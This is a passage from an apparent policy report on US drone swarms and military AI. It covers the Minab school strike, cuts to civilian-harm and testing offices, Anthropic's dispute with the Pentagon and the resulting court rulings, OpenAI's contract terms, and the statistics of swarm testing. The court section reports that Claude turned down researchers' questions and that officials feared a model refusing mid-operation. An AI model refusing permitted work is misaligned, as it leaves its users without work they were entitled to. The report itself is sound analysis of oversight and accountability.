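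Time pressure made the problem worse, because the administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. A senior administration official said that the United States does not target civilians.

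The Pentagon has also been slow to assess what went wrong in the Iran school strike. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that by early July it had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official said a separate investigation had replaced that stage. In October, officials planned to withhold the investigation's report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of early December, the report is not publicly known to have been released. The House and Senate defence bills both contain provisions meant to make the department hand it over.

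People approved the school as a target at several stages, but their approval did not make up for bad information. A swarm operator who selected the school from the same record would have made the same mistake, and Directive 3000.09 would have classed the swarm as semi-autonomous.

### Cuts to the civilian-harm offices

To reduce the risk to civilians, Pentagon staff mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, assessed who might be there and suggested less dangerous ways to attack it. The Biden administration expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The Los Angeles Times reports that Hegseth cut several of these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all, and that CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one.

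None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Their review was not mandatory, though it had become routine. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning. The number of targets alone would have made a full review very hard. At half an hour each, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, which is more than 12 working weeks for one person and just over one week for ten. A review might not have caught the error, but the specialists looked for things like the painted playground.

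The department's inspector general reported in May that the department had lost or reassigned staff working on civilian harm and stopped funding a data system for their work, and that a senior steering committee no longer met. The April doctrine gives more space to reducing civilian harm, which a Joint Staff spokesperson called a key update, but the added guidance is of limited use if few staff remain to carry it out.

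Hegseth has called for "maximum lethality" and complained of "stupid rules of engagement". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch replied that a sole focus on lethality is "inherently incompatible with civilian protection", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. A commander can pursue both lethality and civilian protection, but must give someone the time and authority to stop a strike.

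### What human judgement adds

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, dealt mainly with time and authority. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI rules, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in fast enough. She wanted tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt a system.

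Some experimental evidence supports her concern. Gupta writes that in research at the University of Pennsylvania, people followed an AI assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong, and that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of their accepting a faulty answer. The participants were not soldiers choosing targets, though soldiers often have less than 30 seconds to decide.

The commission opened the hearing with a story from Iraq. In 2004 an Army squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A program that correctly identified them as armed men firing a weapon might still have killed them. But a drone operator miles away could not have seen the panic either, so the story supports having soldiers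 on the spot more than it supports having a person supervise a swarm.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) bases his argument on a wrong decision he made while leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gunners confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, and his men hit the wrong position, wounding two Rangers.

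Ramos thinks that AI might have helped him by flagging contradictions in the reports. He still opposes letting it decide in close ground combat, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in emptier places, such as the open ocean or at high altitude. Ramos had skilled soldiers and plenty of information and was still wrong, so his case doesn't show that people judge better than machines. It is stronger evidence that people can take responsibility for a decision in a way that software can't, because he told his commander at once that the decision was his.

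Other scholars disagree over how much weight human judgement deserves. Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and reasons soundly. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) opposes the weapons even if they follow the law of war better than people do. Ellison's decision helps to explain that view, since the law might well have allowed him to shoot. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military, proposed judging weapons by whether they reduce mistaken attacks rather than by how much control people have. This is a sensible test of accuracy, but officials need to count mistaken attacks to apply it.

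Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told a hearing that the military has limited means of determining whether AI contributes to wrongful strikes on civilians. She proposed adding AI's role to the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, asked to what extent the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

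In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) urges the department to define appropriate human judgement for the whole process of an attack, rather than concentrating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Applying this approach to Minab would have meant asking when someone last checked the record.

### Better data and automated checks

Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that they want more AI in the process, with software that compares each target with public sources such as Google Maps and sends any mismatch to a person. Such a check might well have flagged the school at Minab, which had its own website and appeared in Iranian business listings. Feldstein also told the hearing that AI can help to verify intelligence and detect changes in images. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that after the strike Palantir added a function to Maven that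 looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and that the function has already caught some anomalies. There are no public figures for how many it misses.

This kind of check helps most when it uses independent information. In the April doctrine, planners expect AI to confirm reports by comparing data from several platforms. Ramos also had several sources that agreed, and they were all wrong. If five databases copy the same old entry about a naval base, software will find that they agree completely.

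People also have to review the targets that the software flags. If it flags 5% of 1,000 targets and each review takes half an hour, the team has 25 hours of work, which a small team can finish in a day. If it flags 30%, the same team has 150 hours of work and will be tempted to approve most of the flagged targets without proper review. Staff may also check targets less carefully once they know that the software is checking them, as some at CENTCOM apparently did.

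A swarm's designers could load a map of schools and hospitals onto the drones and program them not to attack within a set distance of those sites. The drones could follow this rule without a radio link, but it would protect only the sites on the map.

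## Limits set by AI suppliers

The Department of Defense wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it. A company that supplies AI for a swarm may add its own limits, which the department can't change without the company's agreement.

If a swarm's control program relies on a commercial large language model, the model's maker could ban certain uses in the contract. It could also train the model to refuse some requests, such as orders to pick targets. If the model runs on the maker's own servers, the maker could monitor for banned uses and cut off access.

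A commander can break a contractual ban while a drone is in flight and face the legal dispute later, but a model's refusal takes effect immediately, possibly in the middle of an attack. These limits apply only to the supplier's own product, so a language model's terms don't cover tank-recognition software written by another company.

### The "any lawful use" clause

In the January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

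A supplier that accepts this clause can't forbid lawful uses of its AI. The AI then has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general (Defense One, 2026). The clause leaves Directive 3000.09 in place, so a swarm that chooses its own targets would still normally need senior approval. But no treaty specifically bans such swarms, so the main remaining limit on them is the directive, which the department controls.

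Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. A supplier that withholds its model from weapons because the model makes mistakes has judged the risks of imperfect alignment to be greater than those of delay.

### Anthropic's refusal

In July 2025, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did Google, OpenAI and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Anthropic's executives said they supported extensive lawful use of AI in combat, except for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

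The company argued that AI was not yet ready to run autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the company's leaders worried the military might use the models where they were unreliable or could endanger lives. Because this objection is about reliability, it would weaken if the models improved.

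In February 2026 Hegseth asked Anthropic to drop both limits and the company refused, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The department claimed to have "no interest" in mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to a personal post on longform.social, which is weak evidence. If so, the two sides disagreed less about the military's plans than about who could forbid them. Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

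On 27 February Hegseth ordered the department to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The government normally reserves this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC reporting. A designation can also keep a company's products out of other contractors' work, so a drone maker might have to remove Claude from anything it sells to the Pentagon.

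The military kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war. By September, officials were preparing to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, describes Anthropic's restrictions as much wider than the company does. He told CNBC on 20 November, as Freedom Bunker reported, that its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and work on weapons. He argued that a product that can't be used for weapons work is a risk because the Pentagon's suppliers are largely weapons makers. His description is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's bid in the orchestrator challenge, a contest for software that turns a commander's orders into instructions for a swarm, which is battlefield management in any ordinary sense. The full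 terms are not public, so outsiders can't check which account is right.

### Two designations, two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. A federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction in late March (Business Law Today, *When Deft Hands Are Needed*), and Judge Rita Lin gave her final ruling in August. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon may still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but under Lin's ruling it may not punish Anthropic outside their direct dealings for refusing its terms.

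The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation a month later. The laws differ mainly in who can create a "supply-chain risk", as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* on Mondaq.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
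| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Designation unlawful; permanent injunction | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government presented evidence of two problems to the appeals court: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that its terms of use ruled out a possible military operation. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that a supplier can be a risk without a hostile motive. The dissenting judge thought the law required a hostile motive.

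The judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and they resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour, so their ruling does not establish that Claude would fail in combat. Anthropic later fixed the problems behind the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government also abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

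The two courts also drew different conclusions about the department's motive from the same facts. Lin found that the department wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. The appeals court concluded that the department acted because the company refused a contract term, and that the company's public advocacy on AI safety was not a factor.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three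 major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

As of early December 2026, no decision on the request or settlement is publicly known. Anthropic joined a White House meeting on 3 December about a voluntary accord on AI safety, but the official account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* does not mention the dispute. The upheld designation remains in force. According to Holland & Knight, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

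### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Hegseth's order against Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". Human responsibility is a weaker requirement than human control, because under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine a commander is responsible even for a swarm that picks its own targets.

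OpenAI has published part of its contract with the department in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

That condition makes the clause mostly ineffective. If officials approved a swarm that selects its own targets, as Directive 3000.09 allows, department policy would not require a person to control each selection, and the clause would arguably not apply. The clause does forbid OpenAI's models from choosing targets for a swarm that officials have approved only as semi-autonomous, but the directive already forbids that. The newsletter article *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk* also finds that the wording does not rule out some uses in autonomous weapons.

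In July OpenAI described its contracts in stronger terms. They allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to the principles quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This wording makes no exception for cases where policy permits autonomy. The company may have negotiated a stricter contract since February or summarised the old one loosely.

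A technical limit may matter more for drones. OpenAI said it would not put its models on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as the one inside a drone. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a distant data centre, so the models covered by the agreement would be unavailable when a swarm most needs autonomy. A model in a data centre could still send orders to a swarm while the link works.

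The Pentagon also seems to have wanted models that refuse less. A contract document that The Intercept (2026) obtained through a lawsuit called for "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said the document was an earlier draft by the department and that the company had rejected the wording, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. Whether the document was the signed version or a draft, the phrase is evidence of what the department asked for.

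Less is known about Google and xAI. Albergotti reported in February that both had accepted "all lawful use" and removed some restrictions built into their models. A department announcement reposted by Campfyre lists eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI the department may run on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Neither source gives any wording on autonomous weapons. Biddle describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, in which the only agreement for classified networks is OpenAI's.

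### AI companies in the orchestrator challenge

Bloomberg's reports are the main source of evidence about which AI companies took part. They rely largely on unnamed sources, though the reporters also saw a document from one winning bid.

| Company | Reported function | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as a partner in at least two bids | Turning voice commands into digital instructions | Both bids selected |
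| SpaceX and xAI | The whole project | Selected |
| Anthropic | Turning a commander's intent into instructions and coordinating the drones | Not selected |

Google also won a place but withdrew in February.

OpenAI's role is the best documented. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026) describes a bid document under which Applied Intuition would supply the swarm interface and some digital commands, Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts, and Noda AI would provide the software that controls the drones. A diagram shows OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machine. Two people said it would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or deciding on targets. An OpenAI spokesperson called the company's involvement "cursory" and said its partners had chosen to use its open-source model. Customers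 can run an open-source model on their own computers, where OpenAI would have difficulty checking how they use it.

The Pentagon's sample command, to move all groups of uncrewed boats five kilometres east, needs only translation. So does "strike the second lorry in the column", provided the software identifies the lorry the commander meant. "Strike whatever is firing at us" requires some part of the system to choose the target, because no person has done so. If the language model passes that order on unchanged, Noda's software or the drones would choose. If the model turns the order into a list of vehicles, it has selected the targets, however the bid describes its function.

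Anthropic's offer went beyond translation to coordinating a fleet, which includes deciding which drone goes where. One person familiar with the bid said it did not use AI for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. The company also proposed joint research with the Pentagon on how to develop and evaluate autonomous weapons safely. The same person said Anthropic saw no conflict with its own limit because a human could monitor the swarm and stop it.

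Under the directive, however, an operator's ability to stop a swarm does not make it less autonomous. If this one person's account is right, Anthropic's ban on "fully autonomous" weapons might allow some weapons that the Pentagon classes as autonomous.

SpaceX and xAI reportedly collaborated on the entire project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Their work could include target selection in the later phases, but no published account of their bid says so.

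The dispute with Anthropic shows that the department would not sign a contract that ruled out fully autonomous weapons, even if it had no plan to use Claude in one. Neither these bids nor the court evidence against Anthropic shows that any of the companies' models is running in a swarm that US forces use. The bids were for prototypes, the refusals cited in court concerned researchers' questions, and the planned operation has not been publicly linked to drones.

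### Suppliers under NSPM-11

In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that also ordered a new version of the directive, the White House told agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also make sure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. They can use contract clauses "or other means" to do this.

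Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The rule covers subcontractors too. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to one year but must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but the Arms Control Association sees it as an attempt to prevent disputes like the one with that company.

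The White House memorandum does not ban restrictive contract terms outright. A term that forbids using a model to choose targets gives the supplier grounds for complaint but no way to stop the system. A model trained to refuse such requests, or a switch that lets the supplier turn it off remotely, is harder to reconcile with the memorandum. OpenAI's agreement lets it run and update classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden requests. Classifiers that only report violations seem compatible with the memorandum, but ones that block requests during a mission might not be, unless the government has approved them.

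### Who should set the limits

The department argues that decisions about lawful weapons belong to an elected government and the officers who answer to it. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and those executives could change their terms between missions. The argument is strongest when armed drones are already in the air, because if a supplier cut off the control software, the operator might be unable to recall them, which would endanger civilians as well as soldiers.

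The objection to supplier limits is weaker when a company states its limits before anyone signs a contract, because the department can buy from a competitor, as it has done. A maker also knows things about its product that a buyer may not, such as which inputs cause errors and how often it produces made-up answers. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the maker can still warn the buyer about these problems, but the buyer is free to ignore the warning.

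A practical weakness of Anthropic's position is that when one supplier refuses work, the Pentagon may do the same work with another company's model and fewer safeguards. Albergotti reported that some OpenAI employees thought their company should serve the military partly to avoid giving xAI an advantage.

Congress could settle much of the question for the department and its suppliers by writing limits into law, which would bind the department whichever supplier it used. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. The Senate's defence bill would require that operators be able to intervene in or end an autonomous weapon's attack.

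## Testing whether a swarm does what its commander intended

A law requiring that operators be able to stop a swarm protects people only if the stop command works when needed. Engineers have to test that command, along with everything else a commander relies on, such as whether the drones stay inside the search area and whether the software can tell a missile launcher from a timber lorry.

### What the directive requires of testers

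The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever process the Department of Defense uses to buy them. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.

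The Pentagon's operational test office directs the military services to test changes made after the first operational trials, to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. The services should use simulation and other automated tools where feasible. If an update gives a swarm a new way of behaving when its link fails, testers must find out what it does in that state. If the update changes how the swarm moves from one state to another, they may have to repeat operational tests of the whole system.

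The directive's glossary calls for reducing wrong attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it does not set a maximum error rate. The directive also makes the research chief responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

A commander's intention must be written down as requirements that a swarm can pass or fail before anyone can test it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often subjective, untestable or poorly defined. For example, testers could check whether a swarm stops attacking within two seconds of losing the link, but they could not test for "meaningful human command", the phrase in the Swarm Forge solicitation, until someone defined it.

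### Why swarms are hard to test

Suppose each drone in a swarm becomes more confident in a label when a neighbour reports the same thing. One drone mistakes a bus for a launcher. A second drone has a poor view and would normally ignore the bus, but the first report raises its confidence above the threshold. A third drone then receives two matching reports. Within seconds the whole swarm is confident that the bus is a launcher, all because of the first drone's error. Testing the drones one at a time would reveal an occasional error but not this chain reaction.

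A swarm may also face too many possible situations to test them all. Ten conditions, such as season, light, dust, jamming and civilian traffic, with four settings each, can combine in 1,048,576 ways. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lists combinatorial testing among the methods to use. In its simplest form, this method covers every pair of settings in a few dozen runs. It is good at finding a fault that appears when dusk and dust coincide, but may miss one that occurs only when the link is also jammed.

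Recognition software tends to do worst on scenes unlike those in its training data. If its developers collect pictures of launchers in summer, train the software on most of them and test it on the rest, it may score 99% and then fail in snow. The manual therefore calls for separate test data that developers never see, including "out-of-distribution" examples, which differ from the training data. An enemy will look for disguises that the people choosing these examples did not think of.

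The manual focuses on software that learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. Engineers often use reinforcement learning to train machines to cooperate, and an orchestrator that understands spoken orders may well use generative AI. The directive's general rules still apply to both, but testers have less guidance on how to follow them. The 2025 guidebook also acknowledges that it is unknown how "black box" components will perform in untested scenarios, and that measures of how well people and autonomous machines work together are not yet mature.

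Updates make earlier test results less useful, because the new version may differ in unexpected ways from the one that passed. For example, a retrained model may recognise launchers better but ambulances worse. According to the manual, even repeated training on the same data can produce different models. Swarm Forge officials want to allow updates during missions as well as between them.

### How many trials are enough

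To claim with 95% confidence that a weapon makes a wrong engagement in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a single wrong engagement. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing *n* trials without an error would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 trials. If one wrong engagement occurs, testers need roughly 4,700 trials in total.

At ten trials a day, 3,000 trials take 300 days. If engineers changed the targeting software halfway through, the testers would, strictly speaking, have to start again unless they could show that the change didn't affect the result.

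The required number of trials also depends on whether a trial means one drone or a whole swarm. If each of 50 drones has an independent 0.1% chance of a wrong engagement, the mission has about a 4.9% chance of at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), or about one in 20. Reducing the mission's risk to 0.1% would require an error rate of about 1 in 50,000 for each drone. Testers would need some 150,000 error-free drone flights to support that claim.

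This calculation assumes that one drone's error doesn't make another's more likely. That is reasonable for errors caused by a cracked lens or a loose wire, but not for errors made by 50 copies of the same program. If the program mistakes snow-covered ambulances for launchers, every drone that sees one is likely to make the same mistake.

In the extreme case, all 50 drones fail together on one mission in 1,000 and work perfectly on the rest. The average is still 0.05 wrong engagements per mission, but all 50 errors happen at once. If the drones failed independently, there would typically be a single error about once in 20 missions, and an operator might have time to stop the other drones.

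Shared software also makes test results look stronger than they are. A company that flies 50 drones on each of 60 missions could report 3,000 error-free flights. But if all the drones on a mission would have failed together, the company has only 60 independent trials. That record would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 5% per mission.

Even 3,000 independent trials provide evidence only about conditions like those tested, so a swarm that makes no mistakes over an empty desert range might still make many over a town.

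### Simulation, real hardware and field trials

Engineers combine several methods, partly because each covers gaps in the others.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the group behaves over thousands of missions with lost drones and failed links | The effect of anything its programmers left out or got wrong, such as how dust looks to a camera |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test, which feeds simulated sensor data to a drone's real computers and radios | Whether the software runs correctly and fast enough on the real equipment | The effects of wind, damage and tired crews |
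| Field trial | How complete drones and their crews perform outdoors | How often rare errors occur, or what happens in situations too dangerous to stage |
| Limits built into the software | Whether the swarm stays within a set area and time | Whether an attack inside those limits is right |

Simulation is the only practical way to run thousands of swarm missions after every update, but the simulated world may lack the feature that confuses the real software. Hardware-in-the-loop tests catch some of what simulation misses. For example, engineers often compress a recognition model to fit a drone's small computer. According to the department's manual, testers should consider how compression might change the model's results.

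Testers can also mix real and simulated aircraft, as DARPA did in its CODE trials. This lets them test a few real drones as part of a much larger swarm, but the simulated drones behave only as their programmers expected.

A demonstration may show even less than a field trial. In a demonstration on a Maryland farm, an operator selected a tank about 200 metres away and assigned each of five drones a part of it to hit. The drones then flew to the tank by themselves and struck it with chalk instead of explosives, according to RTVI's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg report. The drones, which used Auterion's software, could evidently hold a chosen target and correct their path towards it. Because the operator had chosen the tank, the demonstration could not show whether the software would pick the right vehicle on a busy road. In Florida in January, Auterion's drones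 hit inflatable tanks.

Software limits reduce the damage from mistakes that testing has missed. The guidebook recommends "runtime assurance", in which a simple program monitors a complicated one and blocks forbidden actions. Testers can check a time limit thoroughly because the program needs only a clock. An area limit also requires an accurate position, which an enemy can deny the drone by jamming or faking satellite signals.

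Limits on target type are less reliable than limits on area and time because they depend on recognition software. If the software labels an ambulance as a launcher, a rule against attacking ambulances will not stop the attack. A swarm confined to an empty hillside for 20 minutes can do less harm than one that spends two hours over a town, even if both make mistakes at the same rate.

### Failures in trials

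The most detailed public accounts of American trials that went wrong concern boats. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the Navy was trying to launch and recover more than 30 drone boats off California in May 2025 when more than a dozen idled automatically because they did not follow their instructions. The boats were using Lattice, Anduril's control software.

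Stopping is a sensible response to a fault in one boat. When more than a dozen boats stopped together, they became a hazard to other vessels, and crews worked through the night to tow them ashore. The exact cause is not public, but tests of a single boat would miss this kind of group failure.

In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration, according to the Journal passage quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. They also accused Anduril of misguiding the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied that the reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests and that the press had reported them without context.

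Two months later, in another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

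David Jeans of Reuters reported in August 2025 that one person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error. The problems included poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) could face similar problems because it bought Replicator's swarm software separately from the drones.

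DIU then paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, according to two of Jeans's sources. L3Harris, which DIU had also chosen for Replicator's coordination software, said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment on the accidents. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

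Aircraft have also failed in tests. In November 2025, one of Anduril's Altius drones fell 8,000 feet in an Air Force test in Florida, and a second spiralled to the ground in a separate test, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Anduril called the failures "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

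Anduril has a fair point that testers should look for failures, since a maker that never reports one may not be testing hard enough. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* gives the company's example of routine checks that found a software fault affecting an Altius launch tube, which recoiled in a way that raised safety concerns. However, if engineers fix the software after each failure, Anduril's thousands of tests cover many versions, and the company can't simply add them up as evidence for the latest one.

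Anduril's Ghost, a small reconnaissance helicopter, shows why the directive calls for tests against an adaptive enemy. The company sent about 40 to Ukraine early in the war, where they struggled with Russian electronic warfare, according to four people who spoke to Reuters. One person said Anduril had misjudged how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming would affect flights. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time and that it had applied the lessons to a later model.

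Drones and servers also failed because of heat and wind during the US Army's Project Convergence exercise in California, according to Kommersant's *Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026). These accounts all concern problems with flying, steering and communication, which are easier to notice than a mistaken choice of target. None involves a drone that attacked the wrong target.

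### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check weapons independently. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and evaluates those on its oversight list. It also approves test plans for those weapons and for the largest programmes.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the quick delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year.

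Figures from the GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. The air warfare team went from 14 posts to 4, then back to 6. The office also cut its oversight list from 265 programmes to 173. That is about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four at the January 2026 staffing level. These ratios don't include the contractor support that the office also lost.

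GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's ability to oversee tests. Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to support work under one contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

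These findings cover weapons in general, and it is not publicly known which drone swarms, if any, are on the office's list. A swarm that isn't on the list must still go through operational testing, but the service or command buying it would be mainly responsible for that testing. The risk is greatest for programmes on the "middle tier" route, a faster way to prototype and field weapons. By February 2026, only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts were on the list, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Test office staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid some tests.

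The lawmakers wrote that, as of May 2026, the department had provided no analysis to justify the cuts. The test office had also missed a deadline to report to Congress on the effects of the cuts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO made no formal recommendations in its June report, but asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier programmes.

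In a December 2025 report, GAO urged the department to involve testers earlier and to test weapons repeatedly during development. The department fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the lawmakers, it had acted on none of them by mid-August 2026. Repeated testing would suit swarm software because testers could examine each version before the next replaced it.

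The public now has less chance of learning the results, because by 31 July 2026 the department had removed all the test office's unclassified annual reports from the office's website. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon defended the staff cuts as a way to save money. The office has no publicly known findings on drone swarms. Some project teams look for problems themselves. According to KJZZ, six of the ten officials in GAO's October survey of military AI projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

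### Exercises and combat as tests

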